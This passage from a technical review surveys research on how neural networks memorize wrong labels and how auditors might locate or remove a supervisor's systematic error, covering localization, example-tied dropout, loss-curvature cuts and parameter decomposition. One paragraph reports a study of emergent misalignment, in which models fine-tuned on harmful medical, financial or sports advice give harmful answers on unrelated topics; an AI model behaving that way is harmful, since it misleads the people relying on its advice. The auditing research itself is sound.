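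Other experiments suggest that training does little to favour the truth over a consistent mistake. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He scored each model by dividing the probability it gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million weights scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one consistent false rule. The second score was slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. However, the correct solution was still favoured over some consistent errors. Another false rule, which changed only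 one multiplication in each problem, gave 55.6%.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that models learning addition did worse when trained on an earlier model's mistakes than when trained on random wrong answers, even when the two sets of labels were about equally accurate.

### Tests in pretrained models

The networks in *Reason to Rote* were tiny, at most 10% of their labels were wrong, and the errors were random. Du and colleagues repeated the logit lens test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, and again found the correct answer in early layers and the wrong one later. But they had reset its weights first, so they did not test a model that already knew how to add.

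Some studies of pretrained models show similar overwriting. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) used prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens decoded the right answer almost every time at layers 9 to 11 and never by layer 14. With control prompts, it still decoded the right answer 49% of the time at layer 14. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that late layers in two larger models suppressed correct counts of the letters in a word. Neither study involved errors learned from training labels.

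*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared pretrained models fine-tuned on clean labels with the same models fine-tuned after 20% to 40% of the labels were deliberately made wrong. The activations differed most in the layers that held the most information about the task, while attention's ranking of the words hardly changed. This is compatible with errors that reuse an existing computation, but it does not test whether the errors depend on that computation.

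The order of learning has better support. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that matched the label, when half the labels were wrong. At first, the model's most frequent answer was correct increasingly often on both correctly and wrongly labelled problems. Later, its accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind.

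Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how much an early checkpoint helps with real human mistakes. They fine-tuned a pretrained image model on photographs, 40.2% of which had wrong labels, and tested whether a high loss identified the wrong labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the loss scored 0.980 after two passes through the data. Its score fell to 0.757 after 40 passes, when the model had fitted 99% of the wrong labels.

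For cases without an early checkpoint, Li and colleagues developed a method that needs only the finished model. It identifies which weights each example would change most if training continued, then compares that pattern with the average for each class. It scored 0.965 on the same photographs, so the finished model still held information about the true classes. On text, it averaged only 0.723.

The method also worked on some patterned errors. When the researchers relabelled 40% of the trucks as automobiles and made similar swaps in other classes, it scored 0.992. But most trucks still had the right label, and the method computes its class averages from the labels it is checking. If a supervisor had labelled every truck an automobile, the method would have no correctly labelled trucks to compare them with.

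## Mislabelled images and the search for the neurons that store them

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found that their image networks' memory of wrong labels depended on small sets of neurons scattered over many layers. They therefore rejected the view, argued by several researchers in the early 2020s, that image networks learn general features in their early layers and memorize mislabelled examples in the last few. They then devised a way to choose, before training, which neurons would hold the wrong labels.

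### Three tests of the layers

Maini and colleagues trained networks on photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), after changing 10% of the labels to a wrong class chosen at random. They used three methods to look for the layer that stored these one-off errors.

Gradient accounting measures how strongly each group of examples pushes on a layer's weights during training. In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the data pushed about as hard as the other nine tenths together, so no single layer stood out. The two groups also pushed in nearly opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between their average gradients was below −0.75 (−1 means exactly opposite) for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

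For the rewinding test, the researchers replaced one layer's weights in a finished network with its weights from an earlier checkpoint. The network had reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before its 30th pass through the data, so a layer that stored them should have lost them when rewound to that point. Rewinding the last layers that far had little effect. The layers that mattered most differed between network designs and were similar to those that mattered most for the correctly labelled images.

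In the retraining test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels at some point in this training, although the reset layer had not been trained on them. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce them. If the wrong labels had not returned, the result would have been ambiguous, because a network can also lose them when the retrained layer settles on a different solution from the original one.

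### Removing neurons until the answer changes

Maini and colleagues then searched for individual neurons. For a training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, they looked for the neuron with the largest gradient of

$$\ell(x_i,y_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell(x_k,y_k)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and the sum covers the training set, which they approximated with a random batch. The first term favours neurons that support this label, and the second penalizes neurons that the other labels need. They set the chosen neuron to zero, searched again, and repeated this until the network changed its answer. They also averaged the network's answers over several slightly noisy copies of the image, so that the search could not succeed by exploiting a fragile prediction.

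Changing the network's answer required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Over 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Removing the neurons behind a wrong label also did less damage to performance on the rest of the training set. In convolutional layers, though, each "neuron" was a whole channel, which applies one feature detector across the entire image, so five of them make up more of the network than five individual units would. The search also stopped as soon as the answer changed, so it did not show that the network returned to the correct class.

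The number of neurons can itself be used to pick out the mislabelled photographs. It scored 0.89 at this, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike the score for modular addition, it doesn't require researchers to know what a correct solution looks like.

### Example-tied dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off neurons at random, whereas example-tied dropout chooses them according to the training example. In each layer, a fixed share of the neurons, called generalization neurons, always stay on. Each training example is also assigned a small set of the remaining neurons, called its memorization neurons. When the example comes up in training, these are on and all other memorization neurons are off. After training, the researchers switch off all the memorization neurons and test the remaining network.

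The table shows the accuracies before and after this last step.

| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images | Wrong labels reproduced | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell from almost 100% to about 3%, and the network did better on new photographs. A network trained with ordinary dropout still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. This fits Feldman's account, in which a network has to memorize rare examples even when their labels are right.

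### Memorization sinks

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) adapted the method to language models, which often memorize texts that appear many times in their training data. Each text has an identifier that determines which memorization neurons, or "sinks", are on whenever the text appears.

In a small experiment, they trained models on 20,000 short stories plus 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. A model trained with sinks, which were removed after training, had a loss on those stories about 66% as high as that of a model that had not memorized them. It did about as well as the ordinary model on new stories. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated texts and the loss on unseen ones.

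Ghosal and colleagues attribute the result to what happens between repetitions of a text. Patterns common to many texts accumulate in the shared neurons because each of those texts reinforces them. Details peculiar to one text fade from the shared neurons while the model trains on other texts, but they remain in the sinks because these are mostly off then.

In a simpler design, the repeated texts could change only the memorization neurons, and all other texts could change only the remaining neurons. The model learned more slowly, and removing the memorization neurons hurt its performance on new text because the other neurons had adapted to their presence.

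By this account, a quirk would accumulate in the shared neurons, because many examples reinforce it. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that identifiers for topics or domains, instead of single texts, could isolate broader material. If a developer gave all the medical questions in the earlier example one identifier, the rule that the longer answer wins might collect in the medical sinks. Much of what the model correctly learned about medical questions would probably collect there too. The developer would also have to suspect medical questions before training.

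### Searching finished language models

An auditor usually receives a model that has been trained in the ordinary way. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, searched such a model, GPT-Neo 125M, for the weights behind 442 passages that it could continue word for word for 50 tokens. They used gradients to choose 0.1% of the weights and adjusted only those for ten training steps. This removed the memorized passages at least as well as adjusting every weight, whereas adjusting a random 0.1% did not work. One attention head in a low layer, which attended mainly to rare words, seemed especially important. However, the researchers found it hard to remove the passages without also changing how the model continued other text.

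Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a passage, so removing the passage successfully does not show how accurate the search was. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained a small random set of weights to store one new sentence, with all the others frozen, and then ran five search methods on the model. The best method learns which neurons it can switch off together while the model still produces the sentence. When the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and this method could select 0.5%, it found over 80% of the right ones in three of the four models.

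Their other benchmark used passages that models had memorized in ordinary training. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, removing the 0.5% of neurons that the same method chose for a passage lowered accuracy on that passage by 57.7 percentage points and on other memorized passages by 14.7 points. Another method lowered accuracy on the other passages by only 4.9 points, but on the target passage by only 32.3 points. The unintended damage often affected related material. In GPT-2 XL, for example, removing the neurons for one postal address made the model worse at recalling other addresses.

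Chang and colleagues point out that the search may be imprecise, or the model may really use the same neurons for related passages. Shared neurons are a problem for someone who wants to delete one address, but they could help an auditor looking for a quirk, who wants to find what many examples have in common.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, suggest that memorized text is hard to remove cleanly because models produce it partly through their general language ability. They continued training Pythia models with and without new passages inserted into the data, then replaced activations to see which memorized words depended on the passage's opening. Only some did, and the model produced the rest by ordinary prediction. Models also generally memorized natural passages better than the same words in shuffled order. The methods they tested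 for making models forget passages often left the passages recoverable and made the models worse at language in general.

Ghosal and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they tried to remove memorized text from ordinary models. One standard method removed random strings very effectively but struggled with natural stories. They note that random strings are closer to randomly mislabelled examples than natural stories are. The results on mislabelled images may therefore overstate how easily errors can be removed when they resemble the rest of the data, as a quirk's examples do.

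More recent evidence is more favourable to localization. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from throughout training to estimate how much each weight had helped a model memorize a set of passages. When they set a tiny fraction of Pythia-1B's weights to zero, the model could reproduce almost none of these passages, and its loss on other text changed little. In models with up to a billion weights, disabling one attention head was enough.

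The success criterion was easy to meet, though, because a passage counted as memorized only if the model reproduced 32 tokens exactly, so changing a single token counted as removal. The method also needs the memorized passages in advance. Eichin and colleagues say it is still unclear how the method affects the model's other predictions and whether it can be used on wrong labels.

### Locating a fact and editing it

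Even an accurate search may not show where to repair a model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared locating a fact with editing it, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, such as the country a university is in. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject and then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If the correct answer came back, those layers carried information about the fact. To edit the fact, they rewrote weights in one layer so that the model gave a chosen false answer.

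The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding where each fact was located raised this to only 94.8%. Location was also a poor predictor of success when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen facts. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model carries in other layers.

An auditor who corrects a quirk by editing some weights therefore hasn't shown that those weights produced it. The edit may have added an override while leaving the quirk in place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives an example where edits seemed to provide strong evidence for a location that was clearly wrong. A useful check is to repeat the edit at random locations, as Stoehr and colleagues did.

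### Correct classes in the hidden layers

Recovering the correct answers may be easier than finding the weights that store the wrong ones. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained image networks on randomly corrupted labels, then tried to read the true classes from their hidden layers.

Their probe needs no gradient training. For each class $k$, it collects one layer's activations for all the training images with that label, including the wrongly labelled ones, and finds the subspace that captures 99% of their variation. A new image with activations $h$ then gets the class

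$$\hat{y}(h)=\arg\min_k\,\angle(h,P_k h)$$

where $P_k h$ is the projection of $h$ onto the subspace for class $k$. In other words, the probe chooses the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activations.

In one set of experiments, about 72% of the training labels were wrong. A network trained on MNIST with these labels classified 34% of new digits correctly, but the probe classified over 80% correctly using the network's later layers. On pictures of clothing, the network got 25% right and the probe about 75%. Several other simple probes did about as well. The networks had therefore kept much more information about the true classes than their answers showed.

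This works because random errors spread out evenly. With ten classes and 72% of the labels wrong, the images labelled "7" are about 28% sevens and 8% each of the other digits, so sevens are still the largest group. A quirk would remove this advantage. If a supervisor labelled every seven with a crossbar as a one, the "7" group would contain no crossed sevens, and the probe would probably make the same mistake. Ketha and Ramaswamy warn that retraining a network on a probe's labels could spread systematic mislabelling.

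Trusted labels would help, but they make the result harder to interpret. When Ketha and Ramaswamy built the probe from the true labels, it recognized 95% of new digits even in a network whose training labels were entirely random. The network could not have learned the classes from random labels, so the probe learned them from the true ones. Its success shows only that the network's activations still kept different digits apart.

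### What a search for a quirk would need

Maini and colleagues' search would need a different objective to find a quirk. The objective's second term preserves the model's fit to the training labels, including those on the quirk's other examples. In the medical pairs, a neuron that carried the length rule would support 499 other wrong labels, so the search would tend not to select it. The number of neurons might not reveal the quirk either. Because many examples support a rule, changing an answer that follows it could take as many neurons as changing a correct one.

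An auditor could instead search for neurons that matter to the whole group of suspect examples, and use trusted labels to decide which answers to protect. The group's size would help, because quirks of single examples would average out over thousands of them. But the search would also find neurons that the model needs for every medical question. To separate these from the neurons that store the length rule, the auditor could compare medical pairs in which the shorter answer is better with pairs in which the longer one is. Removing the length rule should change the model's choice in the first set but not in the second. The auditor would need to run this comparison on held-out pairs and repeat it with randomly chosen neurons.

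All of this requires the auditor to already have a suspect group. The auditor could find one by checking where the model's answers differ from a set of trusted labels, if that set includes enough of the affected questions.

None of these studies tested whether a search can find a rule learned from a supervisor's errors. Researchers could adapt Chang and colleagues' first benchmark by training a chosen set of weights on thousands of examples of one kind of error, then checking whether a search finds those weights. A real audit would be harder, since ordinary training can spread a rule across any of the network's weights.

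## Sorting weights by loss curvature

Maini and colleagues had to start from a wrong label to find the neurons responsible for it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removed memorized labels and text without searching for each example separately. The method splits a network's weight matrices into components, ranks these by how strongly the loss depends on them across a large sample of inputs, and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. This removed most one-off errors from an image network. Whether it would remove a quirk depends largely on how many examples the quirk affects.

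The ranking uses loss curvature. Moving a trained network's weights a small distance $t$ in some direction changes the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2$, where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. (The slope adds little because it is near zero at the end of training.) A small move raises the loss sharply if $c$ is large, but has little effect if $c$ is close to zero, which means the direction is flat. Memorization looks sharp when researchers measure curvature on one example, but flat when they average over many examples.

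### Curvature around a single example

Slightly changing a network's weights or its input image may make it stop outputting a wrong label it memorized for that image, but usually won't make it miss an example it gets right by a general rule. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used this difference to look for mislabelled images. They measured curvature with respect to the image instead of the weights. For each image, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by a tiny amount and recorded how much the gradient of the loss changed. They averaged this change over ten random shifts and over every pass through the training data.

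The measure was tested on a network trained on images, a random share of which had been given wrong labels. The table shows how well curvature and Confident Learning each picked out the mislabelled images (0.5 is chance). Confident Learning is an established method that compares each label with the predictions of networks trained on other parts of the data.

| Dataset | Curvature, 1% wrong | Confident Learning, 1% wrong | Curvature, 10% wrong | Confident Learning, 10% wrong |
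|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.831 | 0.843 | 0.846 |

Curvature did better when errors were rare, but on the two harder datasets it had lost its advantage by the time 10% of the labels were wrong. Garg and colleagues don't claim it is the best detector. Its scores closely matched Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100, and computing them required one training run instead of thousands. The match weakened late in training, when the network was so confident that small disturbances hardly changed its output, so an auditor who has only the finished network would get a poorer signal.

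Some of the highest scores in the original datasets came from labelling mistakes in which identical photographs had different labels. In CIFAR-100, 36 of the 60 images with the highest curvature belonged to such pairs. Duplicates with the same label didn't score unusually high, because nothing in the data conflicted with their labels. A supervisor who mislabels every similar image in the same way also creates no conflict.

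Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, proved a connection between this curvature and Feldman's score:

$$|\text{mem}(A,S,i)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Curv}(z_i,S^{\setminus i})\big] + c_1$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible loss, $\text{Curv}(z_i,S^{\setminus i})$ is the curvature around example $i$ in a network trained without it, and $c_1$ is the same for every example. The proof assumes, among other things, that removing one example changes the network's average loss very little and that the dataset contains similar examples. Some parts of $c_1$ grow with the size of the training set, so the bound may be too loose to rule anything out. Ravikumar and colleagues therefore rely on experiments to show that memorization and curvature rise together. The theorem also gives no reason to expect high curvature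 around a quirk's examples, because their memorization scores are near zero and the bound allows such examples to have low curvature.

Later work applied this measure beyond image classifiers. *REMIND* (2026) applied it to language models and scored 0.82 at distinguishing text that a model had retained, text that researchers had made it forget, and text it had never seen. In October 2026, Sule, Yu and colleagues tested the measure on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise (*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*). They trained models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet pictures, and on 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces.

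The average curvature around the training images rose as the models copied more of them. On the faces, the curvature around held-out images diverged from the curvature around training images just as copying accelerated. On the ImageNet pictures, the loss on held-out images kept falling, so it did not reveal the copying. But once a model was copying heavily, the curvature around an individual image did not predict how often the model reproduced it. Sule and colleagues also caution that the gap between training and held-out curvature peaked only after copying was common.

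### Averaging over many examples

Merullo and colleagues measure curvature with respect to the weights and average it over many inputs, which reverses the usual relationship. The loss on each memorized example is sharply curved in its own direction, but that direction is flat for almost every other input, so averaging nearly erases the curvature. A direction that carries a general rule may be only moderately curved for any one input, but it is curved for most inputs, so its average stays high.

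Calculating the average exactly is impractical. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and a full description of its curvature has a trillion entries, one for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to make training more efficient. For the same matrix, K-FAC needs only two tables of a million entries each.

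### From two covariance matrices to a cut

Let $a$ be the list of activations entering a weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. The researchers run a sample of inputs through the network, record $a$ and $g$ each time, and average their products to form two covariance matrices:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

$A$ describes which activations tend to be large together, and $G$ does the same for the gradients. To compute $g$, the researchers sample labels from the network's predicted probabilities. They don't use the supervisor's labels, so the ranking cannot depend on whether those labels were right.

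Now consider a component $uv^\top$, which responds to a pattern $v$ in the incoming activations by producing a pattern $u$ in the outputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix is $ga^\top$, so the gradient along this component is $(u\cdot g)(v\cdot a)$. When the labels come from the network's own predictions, the average curvature along a direction equals the average squared gradient along it. K-FAC then assumes that activations and gradients vary independently, which allows it to average them separately:

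$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2\big]\;\approx\;(u^\top G\,u)\,(v^\top A\,v)$$

For all directions at once, this becomes $F\approx G\otimes A$. Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the full table of curvatures, and $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $G$ by the whole matrix $A$.

The best components to use are the eigenvectors of the two matrices. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, the curvature along $u_iv_j^\top$ is simply

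$$\Pi_{ij}=\lambda_i\mu_j$$

Merullo and colleagues call this the pair's curvature mass. They rewrite $W$ as a weighted sum of the components, with coefficients $C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$. They then sort the pairs from highest to lowest mass and keep the top pairs that together make up a chosen share $\rho$ of the total mass. They set all other coefficients to zero and add the remaining components back together.

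For example, suppose $G$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and $A$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. The four pairs have masses of 6, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10. With $\rho$ at 75%, the cut keeps the first two pairs, which hold 80% of the mass, and deletes the other two. The size of a coefficient has no effect on this choice.

K-FAC also treats each layer separately, ignoring how changes in different layers combine. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes EK-FAC, a refinement that keeps the same eigenvectors but corrects the estimated curvature of each pair with one more pass over the data. The illustration below shows how this correction could matter for quirks.

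### An image network with 10% random labels

Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image network with 86 million weights, on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels. They collected curvature statistics from 10,000 training images, then cut the weight matrices in the neuron blocks of the first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass. For comparison, they also cut the matrices using singular value decomposition (SVD), which uses no data and ranks components by how much they contribute to the matrix.

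| Network | Gives the memorized label | Gives the correct label on the same images | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD cut | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature cut | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The curvature cut removed nearly all the memorized wrong labels. The network then classified 66.5% of the mislabeled images correctly, not far below its 71.7% accuracy on validation images it had not trained on. Most of what it had learned about the true classes must therefore have survived alongside the wrong labels. A network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2% on validation images, so the cut recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

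In the last layer, the top 10% of components also responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to mislabelled ones. This separation was usually sharper in networks trained with more weight decay, which had also suppressed memorized answers in modular addition.

A tenth of the labels were wrong, but the errors followed no rule, so no single direction would help with all of them. The result doesn't show what would happen if the same number of errors shared a direction.

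### Recited text, arithmetic and rare facts

Merullo and colleagues also edited OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights and publicly available training data. They collected statistics from about 20 million tokens. They then cut down two of the three neuron matrices in each of three late layers, keeping 60% of the curvature mass, and tested whether the model could still recite passages from its training data and complete 512 historical quotations word for word.

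They compared the cut with BalancedSubnet, which is given a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. The list contained passages from the training data but none of the quotations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
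| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD cut | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Curvature cut | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on the type of passage it was trained on, but much less well on the quotations. The curvature cut suppressed both, so it removed something that memorized texts have in common. However, the SVD cut did about as well without using curvature. The curvature cut had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-weight version of the model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived it, compared with 39.6% for the SVD cut.

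The edited model was much worse at arithmetic. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, its reasoning matched the original model's word for word, but it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. But its score on evaluating logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may depend on directions that few other tasks use.

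The cut also impaired factual recall. Accuracy on TriviaQA questions fell from 78.0% to 64.8%, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included a relevant article. The damage was greatest for facts that are probably rare in the training data. Accuracy on questions about countries' largest cities hardly changed, whereas accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original. An auditor therefore couldn't treat everything the cut removes as an error, as Feldman's theory would predict.

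Merullo and colleagues also used 500 known memorized passages to decide which layers to cut and how deeply, and tested the edit on 500 others. Only the ranking of components doesn't require such examples. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where the researchers work, says that future versions might not need memorized examples and calls the method "not yet mature". An auditor would already need examples of a quirk to tune the cut for it in the same way.

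Merullo and colleagues expect that some of the text could return after further training. How much text the edited model recited also depended on where in a passage the prompt began. Changing the starting point raised the average length of an exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

### How common a quirk would have to be

The table gives an invented example of why the cut might remove some quirks and keep others. Each row describes one direction in the weights of a network trained on 10,000 examples.

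| What the direction carries | Examples that use it | Curvature on each of them | Average over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memorized error | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| A quirk | 500 (5%) | 1 | 0.05 |
| The concept | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The memorized error has by far the highest curvature on its own example but the lowest average curvature. Removing weights in order of increasing average curvature therefore removes the memorized error first, then the quirk, then the concept. If the quirk affected only 1% of the examples, its average would be the same as the memorized error's. If it affected half of them, its average would be 0.5, and it would be hard to remove without damaging the concept.

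The outcome also depends on where the cut falls. Suppose the concept uses 100 such directions, the quirk uses one, and 500 memorized errors use one each. The total mass is 100 + 0.05 + 5, or 105.05. Keeping 96% of it preserves the concept, the quirk and 80 of the memorized errors, while keeping 95% preserves only the concept. An auditor couldn't tell from the ranking that the quirk is lost between those two settings.

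Even a well-placed cut would remove correct knowledge along with the quirk. A correct rule that applies to 5% of the examples, with the same curvature on each, would also average 0.05. Rarer correct rules would rank lower still, so the cut would delete them before the quirk. The edited OLMo-2 model's trouble with company executives is consistent with this.

The average depends on how often the network uses the rule, which may be more often than the rule causes an error. In the earlier medical example, the length rule produced 500 wrong labels, but the network would also use it on medical pairs in which the longer answer was better. If there were 500 of those too, the rule would be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, for an average of 0.1.

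K-FAC could rank a quirk lower than its true average would. Suppose a quirk's activation and gradient patterns both appear only on the same 5% of examples. The true average is 0.05, but K-FAC averages each pattern separately and multiplies the results, which gives 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. This is an extreme case, because real activation patterns also appear on other inputs. The underestimate would make the quirk easier to separate from the concept, but it would also lower the rank of correct rules that apply to few examples. EK-FAC would restore the value of 0.05.

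These averages come from the inputs used to collect the statistics, which need not match the training data. An auditor who suspected the medical questions could leave them out of the sample. The length rule would then look flat, so a cut would be more likely to remove it, but anything else the network used only for medical questions would also look flat.

### Evidence on patterned behaviour

No published work appears to test this method on a supervisor's systematic errors. Merullo and colleagues tested it only on random labels and memorized text. They have released their code, so researchers could repeat the image experiment with labels that follow a false rule, vary how many images the rule affects, and find the number at which the cut stops restoring the correct classes.

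The closest evidence comes from models that learned to give bad advice. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied three versions of the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Such models often start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf identified eight directions that the weight changes in all three models shared. The total curvature along these directions was about seven times that along eight random ones, and none of the shared directions was flat.

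Removing flat directions might therefore leave this behaviour intact. But a severe cut could still remove a direction seven times as curved as a random one, because the most curved directions in a network can be far more curved than average. Nadaf also studied only one base model, did not use K-FAC and did not try to remove the directions by curvature. The model was deliberately trained on bad advice, which may affect a network differently from a supervisor's occasional mistakes.

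*On the Geometry of Memorization* compares patterned labels with random ones more directly, though it measures how a network's internal representations bend as the input changes, not how the loss depends on the weights. Both types of label produced a lot of bending, which was concentrated in a few sharp spikes for random labels but smooth and spread out for patterned ones. Such a measure might help separate one-off errors from quirks, but not quirks from concepts.

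## Splitting weights into mechanisms and comparing a model before and after training

Ranking weights by curvature puts a quirk next to correct rules that apply equally often. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to know what each part of the weights does. Parameter decomposition, a group of methods developed since early 2025, is meant to show this by splitting a network's weights into parts that each have a small, identifiable function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a version called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) to split a complete, though small, language model. The method needs only the model and ordinary text, so an auditor wouldn't have to start from a known error.

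### How VPD defines a part

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where each part has the same form as Merullo and colleagues' components, with an input pattern $v_c$ and an output pattern $u_c$. Average statistics fixed the patterns of those components, but in VPD, training chooses them, and a matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. A leftover matrix holds whatever the parts miss, so the total always equals the original weights.

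The aim is for the model to need as few parts as possible on any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues give each part a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each input. Removing a part with importance 0, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output on that input, while a part with importance 1 has to stay intact. There are too many combinations of removals to test, so a second network learns to predict the importances from the model's activations. Based on its published dimensions, this second network has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model being split.

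During training, VPD multiplies each part by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength $r_c$. The altered model must still give nearly the same output as the original. VPD sets some $r_c$ values at random and others with an adversary, an optimization that searches for the values that change the output the most.

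The varied removals guard against a false decomposition. Without them, training could create a separate part for every text, switch on only that text's part, and reproduce the model's output perfectly. An auditor might mistake such a part for a stored error. The varied removals let parts that are supposed to be unimportant come back on in any combination, so the parts created for other texts interfere and spoil the output.

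The full training objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{leftover}}$$

The first two terms measure how much the output changes under each kind of removal. The importance term grows with the number of parts an input needs. The frequency term adds a further penalty for parts that many inputs need, which favors splitting a part that does two unrelated jobs. The last term keeps the leftover matrix small.

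Two earlier methods could not handle a whole language model. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), made every part as large as the network, which took too much memory. Its users had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need, and it estimated each part's importance from gradients, a method that is often inaccurate. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced the smaller parts, the learned importances and the random removals. But their method had no adversary, and they tested it only on toy networks where they already knew which parts belonged together. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied this second method to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences about athletes. It warns that when a decomposition covers so little of a model's behaviour, the unused parts can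 take on computation that the original model never performed.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

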